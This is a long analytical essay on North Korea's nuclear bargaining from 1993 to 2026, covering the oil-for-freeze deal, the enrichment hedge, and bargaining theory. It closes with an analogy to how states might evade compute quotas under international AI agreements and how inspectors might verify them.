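Another possibility is that North Korea pursued enrichment as a hedge when the deliveries fell behind schedule. The timing of its bulk purchases fits this well. In February 2001, its foreign ministry said there was "no need for us to be bound" by the deal if the United States did not carry it out honestly. In June, it warned that the delay to the reactors could cause the deal to collapse. According to the CIA, North Korea started buying centrifuge materials in large quantities that year. Lawrence also explains the enrichment effort as a response to delay, though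 he dates its start to 1997.

The date of Khan's delivery would help decide between these explanations, but accounts of it range from 1997 to 2002. In 1997, the oil was running late, but KEDO had met the previous year's deadline and was just starting work at the reactor site, so it was early to give up on the deal. By 2000, the reactors were clearly years behind.

North Korean officials told Oberdorfer that they were responding to the Bush administration's hostility. If the CIA's date is right, that can't explain why the programme began, because it started around the time Secretary of State Madeleine Albright visited Pyongyang in October 2000, when relations were better than they had ever been. Bush's hostility could have encouraged North Korea to expand the programme in 2001, when he publicly questioned whether Kim Jong Il could be trusted.

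An Arms Control Association article argues that North Korea kept its nuclear option open to make Washington deliver what it had promised, at first by delaying inspections of its past plutonium production. That delay could work as leverage because the Americans knew about it. A secret enrichment plant could not pressure them until they discovered it, so it makes more sense as insurance in case the deal failed. In *Hinge Points* (2023), Hecker and Serbin describe a "dual-track strategy" in which North Korea pursued nuclear development and diplomacy at the same time. On their account, it had reason to keep a second option even if deliveries arrived on time.

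Pollack argues that both sides defaulted on the deal. By 2002, North Korea resented the slow progress on the reactors, the United States wanted answers about past plutonium production, and neither government saw a compelling reason to keep the deal. The intelligence findings then allowed each to treat its obligations as void. This explains why neither side did much to save the deal that autumn, but it doesn't explain North Korea's enrichment purchases years earlier.

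A mixture of these explanations fits the dates best. North Korea probably continued a small enrichment effort that began before the deal, then expanded it once the reactors were badly late. Both sides' loss of interest explains why the discovery ended the deal instead of leading to a new negotiation. This account remains uncertain without North Korean documents, particularly for the 1990s.

### Whether ending the freeze was the better choice

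John Bolton, the under-secretary of state for arms control, welcomed the intelligence. He later called it "the hammer I had been looking for" to break up the deal, according to the Arms Control Association. He and other opponents had a serious case. North Korea had accepted oil every year while working on another route to the bomb, and continued payments would have rewarded it for this. If enrichment succeeded, the United States would have been paying for a freeze that no longer stopped North Korea from producing material for bombs. The freeze was also easy to reverse, since the spent fuel and the reprocessing plant were still in North Korea.

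Some officials also thought waiting carried little risk. In Pollack's reconstruction, they believed that a few more weapons would not greatly change North Korea's military options, and that isolation might weaken or even bring down its government.

Hecker is among the strongest critics of the decision. Leon Sigal and von Hippel (2023), in their *Book Review* of *Hinge Points*, quote his conclusion that the administration "had failed to anticipate the technical consequences" of walking away. In his view, it never weighed the risks of ending the freeze against the benefits. The unfinished enrichment plant would not be fully operational for at least two years or so, by the CIA's estimate, but the stored fuel was ready to use and held enough plutonium for about half a dozen weapons.

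The administration had this information. The CIA warned in its November paper that if the deal collapsed, North Korea could recover plutonium for several weapons from the stored fuel. Congress received the paper five days after KEDO's board suspended the oil shipments.

Stopping the oil shipments also did nothing to stop enrichment. It ended the freeze on the plutonium plants, which the United States could monitor. North Korea reprocessed the stored fuel in 2003 and tested a plutonium bomb in October 2006. Hecker saw the enrichment hall four years later.

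Bolton's side can reply that the freeze would only have delayed North Korea's weapons program. North Korea would probably have continued enriching, and by about 2010 it might have had uranium for weapons while still receiving American oil. This is a good reason to doubt the 1994 terms could have lasted, but it does not justify giving up the plutonium freeze before getting something in return. Continuing the oil shipments would have cost about $100 million a year.

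As a middle course, the United States could have kept the freeze in place and negotiated over enrichment separately. It had done something similar in 1998–99, when it suspected an underground nuclear site at Kumchang-ri. After months of talks, an American team visited the site and found no evidence of nuclear activity. The same approach would have been harder with enrichment, because the Americans did not know which building to ask to see. Some State Department officials wanted the right to search the country for a plant, but several former officials told the Arms Control Association that North Korea would never have accepted this.

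Even so, if the freeze had held during negotiations, their failure would have left the United States no worse off than cutting off the oil did. Given what American officials knew in November 2002, keeping the freeze was the better choice. North Korea might have ended it anyway, but it would have had to do so while still receiving the oil.

### Enrichment and the arsenal in 2026

IAEA inspectors have not been in North Korea since April 2009, so outsiders now rely on satellite images and photographs the government releases. North Korea appears to enrich uranium at Yongbyon, Kangson (near Pyongyang), and Kusong.

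Whether a site is an enrichment plant can remain in doubt for years, as it did at Kangson. Albright publicly identified Kangson as a suspected enrichment plant in May 2018, as he recounts in *Revisiting Kangsong* (2018). Heinonen argued in December 2020 that new evidence suggested it was not one. The IAEA now refers to it as an operating enrichment facility. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* reports signs that an annex built at Kangson in 2024 started operating in January 2026.

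North Korea began building its newest known enrichment plant, at Yongbyon, in December 2024. Kim Jong Un, Kim Jong Il's son and successor, appeared there in photographs published on 3 June 2026. According to Davenport (2026), in *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, Kim claimed that North Korea had more than doubled its capacity to make weapons-grade material in five years. The IAEA found in a report of 28 August that the building could hold up to 28 cascades on two floors, according to ExchangeMonitor (2026). If each cascade is the size of those Hecker saw, the building could hold more than 9,000 centrifuges.

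VERTIC, a British organisation that specialises in checking treaty compliance, estimates the total enrichment capacity at Yongbyon and Kangson at 90,900 SWU a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is about eleven times the capacity claimed for the 2010 plant. VERTIC calculates that it could produce about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for a dozen or more weapons at Garwin's figure of somewhat under 30 kilograms for an implosion bomb. The small reactor at Yongbyon, which is also still running, makes enough plutonium for about one weapon a year.

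Estimates of the arsenal are fairly close together. In 2025, CSIS, an American think tank, estimated that North Korea had 50 weapons and enough material for another 40. The Federation of American Scientists estimated about 60 warheads in March 2026, according to Davenport. President Trump said 57 in August, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026). North Korea does not publish a number, and none of these estimates comes from an inspection.

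The expansion is continuing. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the agency's board on 18 November 2026 that North Korea had started another extension to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant in mid-September. *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (Korea Times, 2026) reported that the extension's exterior was finished by late October.

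## How the threat to build earned payments

At the start of 1993, North Korea was desperate for fuel. *Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe's 2015 doctoral thesis on how states bargain with nuclear technology, reports that Moscow stopped supplying North Korea on easy terms in 1991 and that the country's energy imports fell by three-quarters in a year. By October 1994, the United States had promised North Korea free oil and two large modern reactors. North Korea got these promises mainly by threatening to use plants it already had.

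### The crisis of 1993–94 as a negotiation

In February 1993, the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The notice period was three months, so if the United States did nothing, North Korea would be outside the treaty by June.

North Korea did not say at first what it wanted, but American officials concluded that it was preparing to bargain for the largest package it could get. Its first gain from giving notice of withdrawal was high-level talks with Washington, and it suspended the withdrawal once Washington had agreed to them.

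At those talks in June, Kang Sok Ju told Robert Gallucci that North Korea could build nuclear weapons but would commit never to do so if the United States stopped threatening it. If punished instead, he said, North Korea would extract enough plutonium for one or two weapons. Kang also asked for energy aid and light-water reactors. Gallucci indicated that oil, and perhaps even the reactors, might be possible in return for a believable commitment. The Nautilus Institute described the reactors as an important issue at the next round, in Geneva in July. North Korea had therefore made its main demand, the reactors, more than a year before the freeze.

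The talks then stalled for a year because each side wanted the other to move first. During that time, North Korea raised and lowered the pressure by sometimes letting inspectors service the IAEA's cameras at Yongbyon and sometimes obstructing them. The cameras needed fresh film and batteries, and without them inspectors could not tell whether fuel had moved to the reprocessing plant. After inspectors found broken seals, North Korea asked for $300,000 before letting them continue.

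North Korea never removed the cameras, though. Volpe argues that they helped it bargain for payment, because the Americans could see that it had not yet reprocessed the fuel and would know if it started.

On 19 April 1994, North Korea told the United States that it would unload the fuel rods from the small reactor. This set two more deadlines. Careless unloading could destroy the rods' evidence of past plutonium production within weeks, and North Korea might start to recover plutonium from them in three to six months. It began unloading on 12 May without inspectors and said the work would take about two months, which left time for a deal. Inspectors arrived a week later and found two unloading machines instead of one, with the work going twice as fast as expected.

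Any operator has to unload a reactor eventually, and North Korea had already told the IAEA that it would do so at some point. The timing, the speed and the absence of inspectors made the unloading a bargaining move.

A military strike was very risky. President Clinton and his advisers considered bombing only the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, the whole Yongbyon complex, or the complex along with North Korea's leadership and armed forces. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in Korea, estimated that the largest option would cause a million civilian casualties and a trillion dollars in damage to South Korea. Clinton did not order a strike, but he strengthened American forces in the region and sought United Nations sanctions.

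North Korea then faced its own deadline. Niksch (2002) writes in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a briefing for Congress, that China reportedly told Kim Il Sung it would not veto a first round of sanctions. In June, Kim revived an old invitation to former president Jimmy Carter and offered him a freeze of the nuclear program. The Clinton administration dropped its sanctions proposal and resumed negotiations.

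The unloading sped up the talks and created something new to bargain over, but it probably did not win North Korea the reactors, since Gallucci had been open to them a year earlier. In 1993, the Americans had wanted North Korea to stay in the NPT, comply fully with the IAEA, declare all its nuclear activities and send its plutonium and spent fuel abroad. The 1994 deal secured the first and postponed the others. Niksch reports that as soon as negotiations began that August, the administration gave up on removing the rods. It also stopped supporting the IAEA's attempts to measure them. North Korea kept the fuel and could use it as a threat again.

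### What the oil was meant to replace

A rough calculation shows how the oil compares with the energy that North Korea gave up under the freeze.

Heavy fuel oil releases about 40 gigajoules (GJ) of heat per tonne, so 500,000 tonnes releases 20 million GJ, or an average of 634 megawatts of heat over a year. A power station that turns one-third of that heat into electricity would produce about 210 megawatts continuously.

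The oil could generate about forty times as much electricity as the only working reactor, which had a capacity of 5 megawatts. Replacing only that reactor's output would have taken about 12,000 tonnes of oil a year, less than one normal tanker load. At the average price KEDO paid up to July 1999, that would have cost about $1.4 million a year instead of $58 million. Even that amount overstates the electricity lost, because the reactor had no power lines to the national grid.

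The oil makes more sense as compensation for all three reactors. Running at an average of 83 per cent of their planned 255-megawatt capacity, they would have produced about 210 megawatts. On this basis, North Korea received about 390,000 tonnes of oil a year, worth about $46 million, for not finishing the 200-megawatt reactor, which was still at an early stage.

The negotiators do not seem to have reached the figure this way. GAO reports that they based the figure on what the Sonbong power station could burn at full capacity, but does not explain why they chose that station. They may have wanted to replace the output of all three reactors and found that Sonbong was about the right size. Or they may have started with what North Korea could burn and used the three reactors to justify it. The American talking points support the first explanation because they defined the lost energy as the output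 of all three reactors.

The delivery schedule fits it too. The 150,000 tonnes due in the first year could have produced about 63 megawatts, close to the 55 megawatts of the two smaller reactors. The full amount was due from the second year, around when American officials had expected the largest reactor to be ready. But the match could be a coincidence, since a smaller first delivery also allowed time to organise the shipments.

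Under either explanation, most of the oil compensated North Korea for electricity from reactors that did not yet exist. The United States accepted North Korea's construction plans as the baseline for that compensation.

The two light-water reactors had a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, nearly eight times that of the three reactors North Korea gave up. The Americans were paying to prevent plutonium production, and the price depended more on how much they feared it than on how much energy North Korea needed to replace.

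North Korea later tried to raise the baseline for compensation. In March 2000, it asked the United States to compensate it for electricity shortages because the new reactors would not be ready by 2003. A commentary in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2001) called this demand disingenuous, since North Korea was already receiving oil as compensation. The oil did make up for the loss of the old reactors, but North Korea was now measuring its loss against the 2,000 megawatts it hoped to receive from the new ones. The Agreed Framework did not entitle it to compensation on that basis, because 2003 was only a target date.

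### Paying to look inside Kumchang-ri

American intelligence agencies noticed a large underground site at Kumchang-ri, about 25 miles north of Yongbyon, in the second half of 1996. According to Niksch, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in a classified report at the end of 1997 that the site could possibly become a nuclear weapons facility by 2003. Satellite images showed thousands of workers digging into a mountainside, but no reactor or reprocessing plant. Officials feared that North Korea intended to build both there.

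In August 1998, American newspapers reported the suspicion that North Korea was building a nuclear plant at Kumchang-ri, and the Clinton administration demanded access to the site. Such a plant would have violated the Agreed Framework. American officials also said that a confidential minute to the agreement barred new nuclear facilities anywhere in the country, although North Korea never acknowledged such a document. But none of this gave the United States a right to enter the site.

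North Korea asked for a large cash payment to let inspectors in, and the United States refused. In December 1998, North Korea asked for food instead. On 16 March 1999, it agreed to several visits in return for at least 500,000 tons of new American food aid. The timing and terms strongly suggest that the food was payment for access, although the Clinton administration described it as humanitarian and North Korea was suffering a severe famine.

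The American team that visited in May 1999 found no nuclear equipment and, according to Volpe, concluded that the site was unsuitable for a reactor or a reprocessing plant. A second visit in May 2000 also found no evidence of nuclear activity. There had been earlier reports that North Korea had removed equipment from the site, so the visits could not establish what it had once intended, but the finding that the site was unsuitable makes a planned reactor less likely.

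The United States had given food to resolve its own suspicion. This may have been worthwhile, because the suspicion threatened a deal that was keeping the plutonium plants shut, but it set a poor precedent. According to press reports, American intelligence agencies were watching at least ten more suspicious sites. At the same rate, access to ten of them would have required five million tons of food.

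North Korea probably had some other purpose for the tunnels and took advantage of American alarm. The evidence that it dug them to attract an offer is weak. It did not advertise the site, and it asked for money only after Washington demanded access.

### Missile exports and other demands

North Korea had already discussed accepting payment to limit its missile sales. In 1992, Israeli officials offered it economic aid if it stopped selling missiles to the Middle East, where Iran was a major customer. By 1993, Israel had agreed to a package apparently worth about $1 billion, but the United States pressed Israel to shelve the deal while Washington dealt with the nuclear crisis. Volpe suggests that North Korea may have learned from the episode that other countries would pay to stop its exports.

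The United States opened its own missile talks in April 1996. North Korea was willing to stop exports if Washington made up for the lost income, but it refused to discuss the missiles it was developing for itself. After its long-range rocket launch in August 1998, it asked for $500 million a year. By March 1999, it had doubled the demand to $1 billion a year, and lost income can't easily explain so quick an increase. North Korea repeated the demand in July 2000.

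The United States refused to pay cash but offered to lift economic sanctions. In Berlin in September 1999, North Korea agreed to postpone further missile tests in return. Clinton officially lifted most of the sanctions in June 2000. The United States gave up little by doing so, partly because it had already promised to reduce trade barriers in 1994.

| North Korea's demand | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
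| Light-water reactors and energy aid | 1993–94 | The United States agreed, in return for the freeze |
| A modernised electricity grid, at an estimated $750 million | 1995 | KEDO refused |
| Cash for access to Kumchang-ri | 1998 | The United States refused, but gave food aid |
| $500 million a year to end missile exports | 1998 | The United States refused |
| $1 billion a year to end missile exports | March 1999 and July 2000 | The United States refused, but lifted sanctions in return for a pause in tests |
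| Compensation for electricity lost through the reactor delay | March 2000 | North Korea received no compensation |

American negotiators could therefore say no even to a government whose threats they took seriously. The difference between cash and goods mattered partly for political reasons, since food aid can free a government's money for other uses. But goods gave the United States some control over what it provided.

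Volpe gives two reasons why the missile threat earned less than the plutonium threat. Preparations for a launch caused protests in Washington but did not create a deadline, as unloading the reactor had. North Korea also promised less, because it wanted payment for ending missile exports while continuing to develop its own missiles.

### When a threat can be sold

A state that wants to be paid to stop must convince the payer both that it would otherwise continue and that it will stop once paid. Volpe builds his theory on the tension between these requirements. As a nuclear programme advances, the threat to continue becomes more convincing, but the promise to stop becomes harder to believe.

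He gives two reasons for this. A state close to a bomb could finish one before others have time to respond, so the payer demands deeper cuts and closer inspection. The state also becomes less willing to give up the programme because it has invested heavily in equipment and training, its scientists have gained experience, and officials and officers have built careers around the work.

The best time to bargain is therefore just after a state becomes able to make plutonium or enriched uranium but before it can quickly produce enough for a bomb. Volpe calls this the "sweet spot". A state that bargains too early has little to offer. In 1975, South Korea tried to use its planned purchase of a French reprocessing plant as leverage over the United States. The United States threatened to reconsider the whole security relationship, and South Korea cancelled the purchase.

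Volpe sorts eleven bargaining episodes by the severity of the threat and the strength of the promise.

| | Strong promise to stop | Weak promise to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate threat | Successful bargain: Italy in the 1960s, West Germany 1969, Japan 1972, North Korea 1994, Libya 2003 | Stalemate: Japan 1964, North Korea 1993, Iran 2005 |
| Severe threat | Bargain at a high cost to the builder: Iran 2013 | Punishment: North Korea 2006, Iran 2009 |

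The theory explains well why North Korea got less for its programme after it had tested a bomb. Volpe (2017), in *The Unraveling of North Korea's Proliferation Blackmail Strategy*, argues that by then even a freeze had become too great a sacrifice for its leaders. The 1994 freeze had been fairly easy to promise, since North Korea kept its plants and could restart them.

His treatment of 1994 is less convincing. He counts a threat as severe if a state can produce enough material for a bomb within a short time. By that standard, the threat in June 1994 looks closer to severe than moderate, because North Korea could have separated several bombs' worth of plutonium from its unloaded fuel within months. He also judges the strength of the promise largely by whether the Americans found it credible at the time. If the main evidence of its credibility is that they accepted the deal, the case does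 little to test whether they accepted because the promise was credible.

In *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, Spaniel (2019) asks when deals that trade concessions for not building nuclear weapons can last. He models two states that bargain repeatedly, one of which could pay to build the weapons. That state does not build if the other can credibly threaten preventive war or if the weapons cost too much, so the other state does not need to offer concessions. If neither condition holds, the other state immediately offers concessions that reflect the value of the programme, and the potential builder accepts.

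The deal lasts because the state receiving concessions would start building weapons if they stopped. Both sides gain from the deal because they can share the money that state would otherwise have spent on weapons.

This account fits the oil deliveries fairly well. General Luck's estimate made a preventive war look extremely costly, and North Korea could restart its old plants cheaply. KEDO could stop the oil at any time, and when it did, North Korea restarted its plants. The account fits the enrichment programme less well, because the oil gave North Korea a reason to keep its known reactors idle but could not discourage work that the United States had not yet noticed.

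In Spaniel's model, a state does not have to start building before it gets an offer. Bas and Coe find, less reassuringly, that a deal is possible only if costly conflict would occur without one. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal has to be more generous, although a state that broke it would face immediate conflict rather than the sanctions that enforce an early deal. A state that expects a generous late offer refuses an early one and keeps building. Bas and Coe report that the historical record of nuclear deals supports these predictions.

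North Korea's case follows the same order. In 1991–92, the United States offered trade and security benefits in return for restraint and inspections. North Korea let inspectors in, then refused to explain the discrepancies they found. In 1994, with war a real possibility, it got a much larger package. It may have held out in 1992 to hide its past plutonium production, though, so the larger package does not show that it was waiting for a better offer.

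Volpe seems to disagree with Bas and Coe about whether a state gains by delaying a deal, partly because they define "early" differently. A state in Volpe's sweet spot has already spent years building, so Bas and Coe might consider it close to success. They also measure different things. A late deal can bring a larger payment but a smaller net gain, because the state has to cover the cost of the extra construction.

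### An illustration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a finished plant would be worth 90 to the state that builds it, would cost 100 to build, and would harm another state by 180. Before construction begins, the builder stands to lose 10 by going ahead. Its threat to build is therefore not credible, and a payer that knows these numbers should offer nothing.

Now suppose the builder spends 40 anyway and cannot get it back. Finishing the plant costs another 60, and the plant is worth 90, so the builder now gains 30 by finishing and its threat to do so is real. It will accept any payment above 30, and the payer will pay up to 180 to avoid the harm.

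If they split this range evenly, the payer pays 105. The builder spent 40, so it gains 65 from a plant that was never worth building. If the payer can hold to the minimum, it pays 30 and the builder loses 10, so a builder that expects this will not start.

The builder can profit without negotiating very well. It breaks even at a payment of 40, which gives it only one-fifteenth of the range above its minimum.

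The next table shows what happens if the builder stops to bargain at different points.

| Spent before bargaining | Value of finishing | Payment with an even split | Builder's gain with an even split | Builder's result at the minimum payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 80 | –10 |
| 40 | 30 | 105 | 65 | –10 |
| 70 | 60 | 120 | 50 | –10 |
| 100 | 90 | 135 | 35 | –10 |

Once the threat is believable, further building adds only half its cost to the payment, so the builder gains most by stopping there. Volpe similarly concludes that more capacity brings smaller net rewards, though here the reason is the cost of building.

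With the same numbers, an early deal can fail if the builder is more confident than the payer that the project will survive. A builder that plans to spend 40 and expects to receive 105 will refuse any offer below 65 at the start. A payer that thinks the project has an even chance of collapsing on its own expects to pay only 52.5 later, so it will not offer 65 now, and the builder goes ahead.

Much of the price depends on how much harm the payer fears. If that harm were 100 instead of 180, an even split would pay the builder 65 after it had spent 40, a gain of only 25. Public alarm about a programme can therefore make it more expensive to stop.

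In reality, the payer does not know what the plant is worth to the builder. If it were worth 110, the builder would have wanted it from the start, and the payment would stop a genuine programme. Construction would look the same whether the builder wanted the plant or only the payment.

### The charge of blackmail

An article published by the Hoover Institution argues that American negotiators overlooked a flagrant violation of the NPT and paid with reactors and oil because they had convinced themselves the only alternative was war. Paul Wolfowitz, a former Pentagon official, told the Senate in 1995 that appearing to yield to North Korean pressure would "lead to more such pressure in the future".

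The dates are strong evidence that North Korea did not build its reactors to be paid to give them up. According to Niksch, it built the small reactor between 1980 and 1987 and had been working on the larger ones since 1984. The American offers began in 1991. Volpe traces North Korea's interest in nuclear weapons to the Korean War. He dates its decision to develop the full set of plutonium facilities to the 1970s, when it learned that South Korea had a secret weapons programme. He agrees with the scholar Victor Cha that countries do not take on such an expensive project "simply to accumulate negotiating chips".

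In the illustration's terms, North Korea was closer to a builder that wanted the plant for itself. It had also paid much of the cost by 1991, with the help of Soviet subsidies. Even a payer that bargained hard would therefore have had to offer it something substantial.

The charge is much stronger when applied to what North Korea did with the plants. It gave notice of withdrawal, unloaded the reactor without inspectors and explicitly linked its plutonium to its demands. That was coercion, whatever its original reasons for building the plants. It is less clear how far North Korea planned this. In his thesis, Volpe thought it unlikely that the country had stumbled into blackmail, but two years later he allowed that it might have discovered the value of its programme by accident. He based neither view on North Korean records.

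Victor Gilinsky, a former American nuclear regulator, made a more practical objection in 1997. The deal left the old plants standing until the new reactors were finished, so North Korea could keep threatening to restart them. It did something close to this in 1998, when the oil ran late. It interrupted the canning of its spent fuel and, as a senator complained in *Senate Hearing 105-652*, began maintenance work at its reprocessing plant. But it was pressing for oil that the United States had already agreed to provide.

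The missile and Kumchang-ri demands are different because North Korea made them after it knew that the United States would pay for restraint. Its missile exports, like its reactors, predated the American offers, but its decision to double the price looks opportunistic. It also received food for opening the Kumchang-ri site, where inspectors found nothing nuclear. Wolfowitz was right that more demands would follow, but the largest of them failed.

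## Could a state paid to stay below a compute quota hide more?

The 1994 payments kept reactors idle at sites the United States already knew about, while North Korea worked on centrifuges elsewhere. A state paid to stay below a compute quota could try something similar with undeclared chips. A large AI data centre is about as hard to hide as a reactor, but a small one may be at least as easy to hide as a centrifuge hall. The state's chances of hiding the chips would therefore depend largely on how many it needed.

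### The traces of a data centre

| | Plutonium reactor | Centrifuge plant | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and heat | Discharges heat that satellites can often see | Draws modest power | Draws heavy, steady power and gives off nearly all of it as heat |
| Building | Large and distinctive | Resembles an ordinary industrial building | Distinctive at 10,000 H100s, much less so at 1,000 |
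| Emissions | Reprocessing the spent fuel releases gases | Very little that instruments can detect from afar | None |
| Supplies | Natural uranium and graphite, which North Korea produced itself | Specialised parts, which engineers can learn to copy | Chips that only a few companies can make |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared sites of different sizes. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, twice the electrical capacity of Yongbyon's small reactor, and need cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A thousand chips can use the kind of cooling found in many commercial buildings, and a hundred need nothing distinctive. In one test they cite, a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones.

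Electricity records have the same problem. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check each one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, as do many ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit is based on a single analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

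Data centres also employ people, who may reveal a secret site. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe two secret programmes that were exposed this way. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's nuclear work in 2002, and defectors revealed that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons. But a small site has fewer staff who could report it.

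### How many chips a violation would take

A rough calculation shows how large a hidden site would have to be. During training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, around 40 per cent of its top speed, and draws about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment. (Koopmanschap and Barten use a lower figure of about 1 kilowatt.) A site with 1,000 chips would draw 1.5 megawatts and take about 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. A site with 10,000 chips would draw 15 megawatts and take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶.

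Koopmanschap and Barten found training ceilings in four of the eight proposals they studied. Scher and colleagues proposed a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, and Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed 10²⁵ in 2025. Miotti and colleagues, in a 2025 plan, and Anthony Aguirre, in his essay *Keep the Future Human*, both proposed 10²⁷. The table shows how long sites of three sizes would take to reach each level.

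| Operations | Proposed as a ceiling by | 1,000 H100s (1.5 MW) | 10,000 H100s (15 MW) | 100,000 H100s (150 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | None of the four | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Stricter ceilings require inspectors to be better at finding small sites. A state could break the strictest ceiling within a month at a site too small for satellites to pick out reliably, but it would need around 80,000 chips and 120 megawatts to break the loosest within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten write that inspectors could not rule out a concealed site of 10,000 chips, and that a site of 100,000 would be difficult but not impossible to hide.

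All of these sites are far smaller than the largest in operation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that the largest, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2026, about sixty times the power of the 10,000-chip site.

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Satellites can reliably find only sites some 600 times larger than that, so enforcing the limit would depend on tracking the chips themselves.

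A hidden training run could also finish before inspectors had much chance to respond. North Korea would have needed several months to reprocess its stored fuel, but a thousand chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in one month. The owner could then copy the finished model and run it elsewhere. Inspectors who found the site later could shut it down, but they could not easily recover every copy.

### Undeclared sites

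*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Inspectors would register chips at the factory or at declared data centres, then use seals, cameras or location signals to check that they stayed where they belonged. The IAEA accounts for nuclear material in a similar way.

If all new chips went to monitored sites, inspectors would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began. Scher and colleagues insist on this search even though new chips will soon outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Their draft combines sales records, power data, intelligence and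 whistleblowers with challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Under the 1994 deal, North Korea would not have to accept such visits until years later.

A tracking system could cover nearly all chips and still miss hundreds of thousands. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends that the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, the two countries would track 98.5 per cent of chips. Companies had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The untracked 1.5 per cent of that stock would be about 300,000, enough for thirty sites of 10,000 each. The plan assumes that untrackable chips will not be feasible for about ten years.

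### Undeclared use of declared sites

The frozen plants at Yongbyon had to stay idle, so inspectors had little need to check what they were being used for. A compute quota would let data centres keep working, and inspectors would have to check what they were working on. An ordinary AI chip also keeps no record of its past work comparable to the evidence in spent fuel.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe two checks. Inspectors would first check that the declared work took place as described, which they could do by repeating a sample of it on computers that both sides trusted. They would then check that the declared work accounted for all the computing the site could have done, which they could do by comparing the total with readings from power meters or other sensors. Security features inside the chips, or devices monitoring the connections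 between them, could provide separate evidence.

Baker and colleagues count six such "layers" of verification, three technical and three that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They concede that a state could probably evade the technical layers until researchers improve them substantially. The other three could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work, because much depends on the loyalty of the people involved.

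The best-developed verification plan covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months. A run of 10²⁴ operations on 1,000 chips would violate the strictest draft treaty, but it would be too small and too short for the plan to cover.

Scher and Thiergart consider one simpler option especially promising: inspectors could restrict how much data passes in and out of each group of chips. The chips could still run existing models efficiently but would be poor at training a large new one together. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would need physical access. Most of the other methods they examined need years of research.

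Physical access can make up for some missing technology. Under the regime Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would have continuing access to monitored sites, and operators would switch off any chips whose work the inspectors could not verify. This is close to the 1994 freeze and shares its advantage that idleness is easy to check.

If the quota limits how many chips a state may hold, inspectors mainly have to count them, which is far easier than checking what the chips are used for. But such a quota leaves the state free to use every permitted chip for one large training run.

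### Capacity rented abroad

A state could also keep few chips at home and rent more in other countries, which North Korea could not do with centrifuges. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 are available to rent.

Renting compute leaves records, because cloud companies have to bill their customers. But only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten studied would make these companies identify their customers, and only one would restrict access for states outside the agreement.

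The United States has started to regulate this market on its own. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said its new rule would stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to supply advanced AI chips to certain data centres anywhere in the world. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

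The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. A customer with that many chips would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strictest proposed ceiling, in about 38 days.

Data centres that work together as one system count as a single site. Those already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also tightens controls on shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there could end up elsewhere.

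The rule shows that a government can regulate rented compute through the companies that supply the chips. But the rule depends on what those companies know about the final customer, and it does not produce a total of the compute Chinese companies rent worldwide. Inspectors would need that total to enforce a national quota, and they could get it only if host countries and cloud companies reported every large rental.

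### Smuggled and untracked chips

Smugglers have evaded the American export controls on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China, about a third of the country's AI compute.

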